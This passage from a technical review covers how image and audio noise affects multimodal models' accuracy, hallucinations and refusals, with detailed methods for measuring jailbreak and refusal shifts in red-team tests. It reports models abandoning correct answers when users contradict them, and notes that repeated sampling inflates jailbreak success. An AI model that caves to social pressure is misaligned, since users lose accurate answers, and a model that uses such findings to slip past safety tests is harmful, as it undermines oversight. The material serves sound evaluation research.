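| Recognition | 53.5 → 47.1 | 37.9 → 36.3 | 34.9 → 29.0 |
| Reading text | 71.9 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 21.9 | 13.5 → 16.9 |
| Knowledge | 40.4 → 35.1 | 20.4 → 18.3 | 27.4 → 20.5 |
| Writing | 44.6 → 39.2 | 23.6 → 21.2 | 27.1 → 22.5 |
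| Spatial reasoning | 69.7 → 61.1 | 28.5 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 20.7 |
| Mathematics | 65.4 → 53.5 | 11.5 → 3.8 | 7.7 → 7.7 |

Knowledge scores fell in all three models, even though noise in the input can't erase what a language model knows. The likely reason is that a model has to recognise a landmark or a dish before it can answer questions about it. Mathematics scores probably fell for a similar reason, because a single misread digit makes the whole answer wrong.

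The drops in the mathematics scores are less dramatic than they look. Scores of 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.5% and 65.4% match 1, 2, 3 and 17 correct answers out of 26. If there were 26 questions, LLaVA lost two correct answers and InternVL2 lost credit equal to about three. MiniGPT-4's gain in reading text is odd, since noise should make letters harder to read. Wang and colleagues take it as another sign that the model isn't robust, but its score was so low to begin with that the gain could also come from a few lucky answers.

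Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to training without noisy images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that vision-language models in general cope fairly well with many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many low-quality photographs. Both could be right about different models, but tests of newer models at several noise levels mostly favour the second view.

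### Accuracy at increasing levels of image noise

The most complete curve comes from Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They trained a small connector between a vision encoder and GLM-5.3, a large text-only model. They then tested the combination on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with images from 30 academic subjects. They added the noise to the images before any preprocessing.

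| Sigma, 0 to 1 | Accuracy | Change from clean (95% interval) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64.6% | +1.7 (−0.3 to +3.6) | 1,730 |
| 0.05 | 64.7% | +1.9 (−0.1 to +3.8) | 1,730 |
| 0.10 | 63.2% | +0.4 (−1.5 to +2.2) | 1,730 |
| 0.25 | 55.6% | −5.6 (−10.6 to −0.6) | 180 |
| 0.50 | 51.7% | −9.4 (−15.6 to −3.3) | 180 |
| 1.00 | 41.3% | −21.4 (−24.5 to −18.4) | 1,550 |

Clean accuracy was between 61% and 63% on all three sets of questions. The small gains at low noise could be due to chance. The model scored 41.9% without an image, so the image no longer helped at a sigma of 1.0. A clean image adds 21 points. A sigma of 0.25 removed about a quarter of that benefit and 0.5 removed nearly half, although 180 questions give only a rough estimate.

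Commercial models show a similar tolerance of low noise levels. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten hosted models on computer-generated diagrams, with questions on topics such as angles, gears and shadows. The program that draws each diagram also calculates the correct answer, so there are no labelling errors. The noise had sigmas of 15, 25 and 40, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale.

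| Model | Clean | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 47.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.4% | 42.4% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
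| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4% | 41.8% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 41.8% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 39.4% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 5 had the second-best clean score but lost the most under noise, about six points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost nothing, so a high clean score does not guarantee noise tolerance. Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating the small differences as a precise ranking. Each model also sampled its answers at its provider's default settings, which adds some randomness. The same models were far more sensitive to social pressure. When a user contradicted a correct answer without giving a reason, the models abandoned it in 6% to 73% of cases, after subtracting how often they changed their answer with no contradiction.

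*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compared noise with other kinds of image damage by testing 49 transforms on open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. Gaussian noise at a sigma of 0.02 raised average accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, by at most 0.2 points. At a sigma of 0.10, the highest setting, it was not among the five most harmful transforms for any of the nine models in the main comparison.

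Shot noise did much more harm. At its highest setting, it lowered MMBench scores by an average of 5.1 points for the Qwen models and by 12.9 for Gemma. The settings weren't equally strong, though, so these results don't show that shot noise is inherently harder for models. If Saxena and colleagues used ImageNet-C's formula, shot noise with scale $c$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/c}$ at brightness $x$. Their scales of 25, 10 and 5 would then give about 0.14, 0.22 and 0.32 on mid-grey, so even the mildest shot noise would have been stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise.

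Upsampling lowered scores the most, by 26 to 34 points at its highest setting. Even mild glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1 points on average. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such transforms disturb the shapes inside each patch that the encoder reads, whereas noise leaves them in place. This fits the earlier calculation that independent noise largely averages out over a patch.

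### When a flat curve is misleading

Noise in an image can lower a model's score only if the score depends on the image. Saxena and colleagues tested this dependence by removing the images. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can often work out or guess the answer from the text. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher under 74% of the transforms than it did on clean images. These higher scores are weak evidence that it handles noisy images well, because its clean score was only 7.1 points above its score without images.

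Averages also understate how many answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Across all the transforms at their highest settings on MMBench, 6.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 4.5 points. Red teams likewise undercount changes when they compare only overall refusal rates.

Noise can also change a model's internal representation of an image without changing its answer. *Response Wide Shut?* compared accuracy at several stages inside vision-language models and found that corruptions reduced accuracy less in the final answers than at earlier stages. The final answers looked more robust partly because they used less of the visual information to begin with.

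In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an unmodified model scored 59.3%, 60.9% and 58.3% at three increasing levels of Gaussian noise on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes. Without a test at a stronger noise level or a score with the image removed, it's unclear from these scores whether the model is robust to noise or relies on good guesses.

### Why a noisy picture can produce invented detail

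A vision-language model combines what it sees with what its training makes likely. Suppose it has to name the colour of a black banana. Bananas in text are usually yellow, so before looking it might favour "yellow" over "black" by 9 to 1. In simplified form, the odds after looking are

$$\frac{P(\text{black}\mid \text{image})}{P(\text{yellow}\mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{black})}{P(\text{yellow})}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{black})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{yellow})}$$

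Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a banana is yellow rather than black. If a clean image is 100 times more probable for a black banana than for a yellow one, the odds become 100 to 9 in favour of "black". If noise reduces that factor to 3, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "yellow". The model then answers "yellow", although neither the picture nor the noise contains that colour.

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that as they added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became a less likely answer and "yellow" and "green" became more likely. They also found that models given noisy pictures tended to report objects that weren't there, such as a dining table. These objects were common in the training images or often appeared alongside something that was in the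 picture.

The encoder may be part of the cause. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes a finding by Bao and colleagues that corruption makes CLIP encoders produce more similar vectors for different images. The language model then has less information to distinguish the images and must rely more on its learned priors.

Newer models show the same tendency, but plain noise often causes only a little of it. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) used pictures that contradict what a model would expect and counted how often the model sided with the picture:

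| Model | Clean | Strongest noise | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 76% | 66% | 41% |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| Idefics2 | 50% | 47% | 32% |

Noise can also make models miss things instead of inventing them. In an example from *What do your logits know?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly said that a picture contained a grey sphere, but switched to "No" even at fairly low levels of Gaussian noise. Llama-3.2-11B kept answering "Yes" at every level. This is hard to interpret, because a model that could no longer see the sphere but tended to say "Yes" would give the same answer. Tests of invented detail therefore need questions about absent objects as well as present ones.

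### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues developed visual contrastive decoding, which runs a model on an image with and without added noise and uses the difference between the outputs to correct each word as the model generates it. If noise brings out the model's assumptions, this comparison should show which words come from the picture and which come from those assumptions.

The noise is harsher than in a typical robustness test. It follows the procedure that image generators use in training, which fades the picture a little and adds a little Gaussian noise at every step. With a constant step size $\gamma$, the image after $t$ steps is

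$$v_t = (1-\gamma)^{t/2}\,v_0 + \sqrt{1-(1-\gamma)^t}\;n, \qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, for example, 100 steps leave 61% of the picture's contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.80.

For each possible next word $y$, the model produces a logit, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Given the text so far $x$, the clean image $v$ and the noisy image $v'$, the method calculates

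$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid v,x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid v',x)\big]$$

Suppose that, given the clean image of the banana, the model assigns "yellow" a logit of 2.0 and "black" 1.8, so the wrong word is slightly more likely. With the noisy image, "yellow" rises to 2.5 and "black" falls to 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the setting Leng and colleagues used, the corrected logits are 1.5 for "yellow" and 3.1 for "black", which gives "black" a probability of 83%.

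The subtraction could also promote an absurd word only because it was very unlikely with the noisy image. To prevent this, the method considers only words at least a tenth as probable as the top word with the clean image. Leng and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, the method raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) by up to 7.4 points.

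*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes this explanation. It argues that the gains don't come from fewer hallucinations, and that noise makes a model overlook random parts of an image rather than fall back on language. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B counted four uncut fruits in the clean picture, then three, two and none after 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise. That pattern doesn't look like a model replacing the picture with its expectations. In addition, the baseline in the original comparison drew its words at random from the full distribution, so the rule that excludes unlikely words could have improved accuracy without the noisy image.

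The method also has practical drawbacks. *ClearSight* (2025) points out that processing a second image makes the model much slower, and that subtracting the language model's expectations can make its text less coherent. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) keeps the subtraction but estimates those expectations from the model's early layers, so it needs no noisy image. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing contrastive decoding methods, includes the version with Gaussian noise.

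The dispute is more about the remedy than the banana effect. Noise can make a model more likely to rely on its priors, answer "no" or omit things at random, depending on the model and the question.

### Speech recognition and audio questions

For speech, errors increase slowly at first and then very quickly as noise increases. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a study of robots that communicate by sound, tested Whisper on synthetic speech mixed with Gaussian, pink and brown noise. It measured errors using the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text.

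| SNR | Whisper's character error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1% |
| 10 dB | 5.4% |
| 5 dB | 7.6% |
| 0 dB | 35.8% |
| −5 dB | 64.5% |
| −10 dB | 89.2% |

At 5 dB SNR, Gaussian noise alone gave an error rate of 7.9%, brown noise 8.6% and pink noise 9.2%. The type of noise mattered much less than lowering the SNR by another 5 dB. Synthetic speech is clear and regular, so error rates may be higher for real speakers at the same SNR.

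Some recent recognisers handle everyday noise well. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a system for more than 1,600 languages. The system's larger version had character error rates of at most 10% in every group of languages, even on the noisiest few per cent of test recordings. Those recordings contained natural background noise, and people seldom record themselves in conditions as bad as white noise at 0 dB.

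It takes more noise to disrupt answers to questions about sounds than to disrupt exact transcription. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) added Gaussian white noise at five levels to the recordings for three sets of questions. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni both kept most of their accuracy down to 0 dB, but it fell rapidly at −10 and −20 dB. Many of the questions were about a speaker's gender, language or emotion, or which animal was making a noise. A model can answer those without catching every word, so a spoken request that depends on one word could become unintelligible at a lower noise level.

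OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio was also stable when comparing spoken chatbot answers. In *AudioJudge* (2025), 73% to 93% of its verdicts, depending on the verdict, stayed the same after white Gaussian noise was added at an SNR of 1 dB. Random choice would leave about 33% unchanged. *CMDAR* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, replaced the recordings entirely with noise, and the accuracy of GPT-4o Audio and several Qwen systems fell close to chance.

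The newest models have more trouble with competing voices. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tested how well models and people could recover information from a background speaker while someone else talked in the foreground. When the background speaker was 8 dB louder, people succeeded 98.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.5%. When the background speaker was 8 dB quieter, both succeeded about 16% of the time. These figures don't apply to white noise, which contains no competing words.

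### Answers to things nobody said

In *MSI-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 admitted it couldn't hear the recording in 42% to 56% of its failures, whatever the background speaker's volume. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted this in 44% of its failures when the speaker was loudest but only 6% when the speaker was quietest, even though it missed more then.

Mousavi and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they used white noise. They used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's reasoning about an altered recording matched its reasoning about the clean one. At −20 dB, the noise almost completely masks the original sound, so a high rating suggests that the model is describing things it can't hear. On MMAU, a general audio benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.57 at −20 dB and 3.65 on complete silence. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.22 and 3.39, and more often answered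 that it couldn't hear anything. The gap is modest, and some similarity is inevitable because the written question and its answer options stay the same and can suggest a line of reasoning without any sound.

The largest test of invented speech, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, including everyday sounds and silence, so any text in the output was an error. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The text was often repeated acknowledgements, phrases typical of subtitles, or words for applause and animal noises. The error rate varied with the length of the recording.

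Invented text is much rarer in recordings that contain speech. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, found unsupported text in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, and more often when the recordings had long pauses. About 38% of the invented passages were potentially harmful or misleading.

Audio language models built on Whisper don't necessarily have this fault, because most use only its encoder, and the invented sentences come from its decoder, the part that writes text. A voice assistant that first transcribes the user's speech with Whisper is more exposed, because its language model receives any invented sentence as though the user had said it. The fault can also spread through training. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained other recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts.

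Removing recordings without speech before transcription is difficult. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Silero, a widely used speech detector, correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds, so it could let nearly 40% of pure noise through. *Calm-Whisper* instead changes some of the recogniser's attention heads, which reduced invented text on such recordings by more than 80% without making the recogniser worse at transcribing real speech.

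## How to tell whether noise changed a model's refusals

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful written requests sent without an image and 97.1% of them when an image of pure Gaussian noise was attached. With a plain white image, it refused 95.6%. Almost all of the increase therefore came from attaching an image, and at most 1.5 points, or about seven of the 472 requests, came from the noise. Without the white-image comparison, a tester would have attributed all 11.5 points to the noise.

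### Comparisons that isolate the noise

A tester can separate the possible causes of a change by altering one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|
| Text only, then text with a blank image | The presence of an image |
| Blank image, then a clean picture | What the picture shows |
| Clean picture, then the same picture with noise | The noise |
| Noisy picture, then the same picture with a new seed | The particular noise pattern |
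| Clean picture, then exactly the same input again | Random variation in the model's answers |

Everything except the noise has to stay the same, including the file format, the image size and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

The noise image and the blank image had similar effects in the other models too. On harmful requests, the refusal rates with the two images differed by at most 2.1 points in all ten models. On harmless requests, every model refused more often with the noise image, but the difference was less than 4 points in eight of the ten. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B had the largest differences. The standard version refused 3.1% of harmless requests with a blank image, 10.4% with noise and 10.8% with an ordinary photograph, so the increase doesn't seem specific to noise.

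For a spoken request, the clean baseline is the original recording. If the request is written and the sound is only background, silence is the equivalent of a blank image. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six audio language models written reasoning questions along with five seconds of silence, quiet Gaussian noise or everyday sounds. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% both without audio and with silence, but adding silence switched about 10% of its answers between right and wrong, in equal numbers each way. Gaussian noise switched about as many. They did not measure refusals, but their result shows that silence is a necessary control, because without it a tester would blame the noise for changes that silence also causes.

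The choice of seed matters because each noise pattern is a single random draw. If a tester uses the same seed for each of a thousand images of the same size, they all get the same noise, and the result may depend on that particular pattern. Running every request with several seeds shows how much the refusal rate varies between patterns. The tester should then average the results, because counting a request as a success if any seed works would turn the test into repeated sampling.

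Many models do not respond consistently to the same input. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B received 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). It refused 83% of the time, but its decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. When only the seed varied, the share of prompts with a change rose from 5.1% at the lowest temperature to 23.6% at the highest.

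These changes quickly raise the measured success rate when a tester counts a request as successful if any try succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study using the same requests, 31% succeeded on a single try, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were barely harmful, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of a jailbreak's apparent advantage can come from the extra tries.

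### The blank-image study

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of the effect of merely including an image. The study covers 17 open models, five of which have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, for a total of 22 settings. Each setting was tested on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusal. None of the requests mentioned an image.

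Zhang and colleagues sent every request in five ways: as text alone, with a white image of 1,024 by 768 pixels, with one fixed photograph, with one of twenty photographs in rotation, and with neutral filler text instead of an image. They set the temperature to 0 and used another open model, Gemma-4-31B, to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

The blank image clearly made the model refuse more readily in 10 of the 22 settings and less readily in 7. The table shows some of the results, with each refusal rate given first for text alone and then with the blank image. The last column gives the threshold shift, which is positive when the model refuses more with the image.

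| Setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% → 23.0% | 71.0% → 89.2% | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% | +0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9% → 45.3% | 92.7% → 91.6% | +0.03 (not clear) |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | −0.29 |
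| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% | −0.95 |

It is hard to predict whether a blank image will make a model stricter or looser. The Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL-8B moved in opposite directions by about the same amount, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain why models differ. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of a blank image on one model and subtract it from the results of another.

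### Separating the threshold from the ability to tell requests apart

A model may refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become worse at recognising them, or because it has become less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. It also assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with the harmful curve centred on a higher score. The distance between the curves measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and a higher threshold means that it is less willing to refuse.

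Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. To avoid rates of exactly 0% or 100%, Zhang and colleagues add half a refusal to each count $r$ and one request to each total $n$:

$$H = \frac{r_{\text{harmful}}+0.5}{n_{\text{harmful}}+1}, \qquad F = \frac{r_{\text{harmless}}+0.5}{n_{\text{harmless}}+1}$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The separation $d'$, the threshold $c$ and the threshold shift $\Delta$ are

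$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big], \qquad \Delta = -(c_{\text{image}}-c_{\text{text}})$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean is one of two versions of an older model released with VLGuard, a safety-training project. With text alone, it refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones, which gives $z$ values of 0.30 and −0.81. The separation is 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.11, and the threshold is (0.81 − 0.30) / 2, or about 0.25. With the blank image, the refusal rates fell to 29.3% and 4.8%, with $z$ values of −0.54 and −1.66. The separation barely changed, at 1.12, but the threshold rose to 1.10.

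The threshold therefore moved by 0.85 ($\Delta = -0.85$), while the separation hardly changed. The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, but refused only at a much higher danger score. A tester would have reported a serious loss of safety from the harmful requests alone, or a welcome drop in needless refusals from the harmless ones alone.

Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmful requests halved while its refusals of harmless ones stayed about the same, so its separation fell from 1.76 to 1.01. Separation fell in 8 of the 22 settings, rose in 3 and did not clearly change in 11.

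The same two measures can help explain the result of a noise test. If noise only makes a model more cautious, refusals rise on both the harmful and harmless sets, and $d'$ stays about the same. If noise makes the requests unintelligible, the model can't tell harmful from harmless, so the two refusal rates converge and $d'$ falls towards zero. This happens whether the judge counts "I can't make that out" as a refusal or as an answer.

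System prompts also move the threshold, so a comparison needs the same system prompt in every condition. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same measures to 13 language models using text alone. The average threshold was 0.55 when system prompts told the model to prioritise answering and 0.30 when they told it to prioritise refusing, a difference of 0.25. The threshold moved in the same direction for all 13 models, though the three commercial ones answered only about 30 requests per condition. A blank image moved the threshold by more than 0.25 in 14 of the 22 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, although the models and requests were different.

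### Presence or content?

The image's content made little difference in most settings. Across the 22 settings, the shifts caused by the blank image had a correlation of 0.97 with those caused by the single photograph and 0.93 with those caused by the twenty photographs. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct was one exception, shifting by 0.64 with the blank image but by only 0.12 with the varied photographs. Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller, larger and multiple blank images in 15 settings with a clear shift, and none of these changes reversed its direction.

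An image also makes the input longer, because the encoder turns it into hundreds or thousands of tokens, the units a language model processes. To check whether length was the cause, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with filler text of the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings, the text had a much smaller effect or the opposite effect. In the other four, the text's effect was about as large as the image's or larger, so length could explain the image's effect in those settings.

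Experiments on the models' internals suggest that the image affects the final decision to refuse. In these models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In most settings the image came after the request, so it couldn't have changed how the model processed the request's tokens, yet refusals still changed. When Zhang and colleagues blocked MiMo-VL's tokens after the image from drawing on it, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 67.9% back to 96.0%, slightly above the 93.9% for text alone.

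Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of 100 harmless requests from 44 to 81. The image also changed the model's internal state just before it started to answer. Adding the average of that change to requests without an image raised refusals to 65, whereas adding a random change of the same size lowered them to 39.

Zhang and colleagues say these results disprove the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. That study kept only harmful requests that at least eight of its ten models refused as plain text, and its harmless requests were ordinary instructions that models almost always follow. Refusal rates that start near 100% or 0% have little room to move. The risky-sounding requests from OR-Bench leave much more room, because models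 refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them when given text alone.

Even so, the blank image had an effect in the earlier study. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.1% to 15.3%, and its refusals of harmful ones also rose. Refusals may still depend primarily on the text, but the image mattered nearly as much for LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean. Exchanging harmful requests for harmless ones lowered its refusals by 41 points, and attaching a blank image to the harmful ones lowered them by 33. The text usually determines whether a model refuses a plainly harmful request, while refusals of borderline requests are much more sensitive to the image.

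Zhang and colleagues did not test noisy images or commercial models. They also measured refusals, not whether the answers contained anything harmful.

### When the judge mistakes a description for compliance

A model that receives a degraded input often does something other than answer or refuse, such as describing the image, transcribing the recording or asking what the user meant. If the image contains a harmful request, a description of it repeats the harmful words, and an automatic judge may score that description as compliance.

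Hughes and colleagues found this when they checked, by hand, every answer that their judge had flagged as harmful in their 2024 study of repeated random transforms. These are the false-positive rates they reported for images and audio:

| Model | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | – |
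| GPT-4o mini | 3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% |

With text, the false positive rate for Gemini 1.5 Flash was only 3%, so the judge was much less reliable when the same model received images. The answers it wrongly flagged included captions, transcripts, clarifying questions, attempts to solve the input as a puzzle, and answers that broke off before giving any useful detail. Hughes and colleagues had already tried to filter out such answers automatically, for example by rejecting those that were under 50 words or barely differed from the request. Their images had no Gaussian noise and their recordings combined several transforms, so the false positive rates for noise alone could be higher or lower. They reviewed only flagged answers, so the figures don't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

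Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such errors affect a measured attack success rate. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of other answers that it flags by mistake, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests with or without noise, and that the judge catches 90% of them. With clean inputs, the judge wrongly flags 1% of the other answers, and the measured rate is 4.5% + 0.95%, or about 5.5%. If noise leads to more descriptions and the judge wrongly flags 6%, the measured rate is 10.2%. The noise seems to have nearly doubled the attack's success, although the model is no more harmful than before. (The percentages that Hughes and colleagues report can't replace FPR in this formula, because they appear to be shares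 of the flagged answers, not of all harmless answers.)

Repeated tries make a false success more likely. If the judge wrongly marks one answer in a thousand as a success and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 tries.

Judges can also err in the opposite direction. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that safety tests often count clarifying questions as refusals, whereas the judge Hughes and colleagues used sometimes counted them as jailbreaks. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* counts a generic non-answer as a refusal. The same reply to a noisy recording could therefore raise the attack success rate in one study and the refusal rate in another.

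A second judge can show how much this matters. In the blank-image study, two judges agreed on 95.3% of 85,927 answers and found almost the same shifts. The judges in *The Instability of Safety* agreed less well, with a kappa of 0.62 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). For a noise test, reading a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from each condition is more reliable.

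### Requests the model can't understand

Noise can lower an attack's success rate just by making the request unintelligible. If $u$ is the share of harmful requests that the model understands and $s$ is the share of those it answers harmfully, the attack success rate is roughly $u \times s$. Suppose a model understands every clean recording and gives harmful answers to 20% of them. If noise makes 40% of the recordings unintelligible and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. The model looks safer even though it still gives harmful answers to 20% of the requests it understands.

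The refusal rate can fall at the same time. A model that mistakes a harmful spoken request for a harmless one may give a long, helpful answer to the wrong question. A judge that checks only for refusals would then count one fewer refusal, even though a judge that checks for harm would find none in the answer.

Testers can estimate $u$ by adding the same noise to harmless requests of similar length and checking whether the answers address them. Asking the model to repeat the harmful requests is less reliable, because it may refuse to repeat words it understood. It also helps to record unintelligible inputs and clarifying questions separately, rather than as "refused" or "complied".

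### How large a difference has to be

Even with good controls and a perfect judge, a small difference may be due to which prompts happened to be in the test. If a tester uses $n$ different prompts in each condition and the rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 1,200 prompts per condition and refusal rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is the square root of 0.5/1,200, or about 2 percentage points. A measured difference of 2 points is therefore about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +6 points. The tester would need about 5,000 prompts per condition for a 2-point difference to be two standard errors. For rates near 10%, the standard error with 1,200 prompts per condition is about 1.2 points.

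Sending the same prompts in both conditions usually gives a more precise result, because only the prompts whose outcome changes matter. If $a$ prompts change from refused to answered and $b$ change the other way, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

If 40 of 1,200 prompts change one way and 16 change the other, the net difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.6, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If 300 change one way and 276 the other, the net difference is still 2 points, but the standard error is 2.0, no smaller than it would be without pairing. Resampling the clean input shows how many of these changes would have happened without noise.

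Testing many models or noise levels also creates false alarms. With 22 comparisons at the 95% level, about one would show a clear shift by chance even if the images had no effect. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with intervals widened to account for the 22 comparisons, and 16 of their 17 shifts remained clear. The exception was Qwen3-VL-32B, whose refusals rose by less than 2 points on either set of requests.

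## Gaussian noise on images and harmful outputs

Adding Gaussian noise to an image makes some open vision-language models more likely to write toxic text. In the main experiment, noise with a sigma of about 0.1 raised the share of toxic outputs by 2 to 9 percentage points, mostly by increasing swearing and general rudeness. There is little evidence that noise gets models to answer dangerous requests they would otherwise refuse. Drawing the request as text inside an image usually reduces refusals more than adding noise does.

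### The toxicity experiment

The experiment comes from *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, in which Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary answers on MM-Vet. To test safety, they used 1,200 prompts from the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. Prompts in this subset tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Each model received a prompt with a harmless, unrelated picture, either clean or with Gaussian noise, and wrote a continuation.

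Perspective API, an online service that rates text, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1 on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, sexually explicit content, identity attacks and threats. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any score was above 0.5. They took this design from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), which used it to test images optimised to jailbreak a model.

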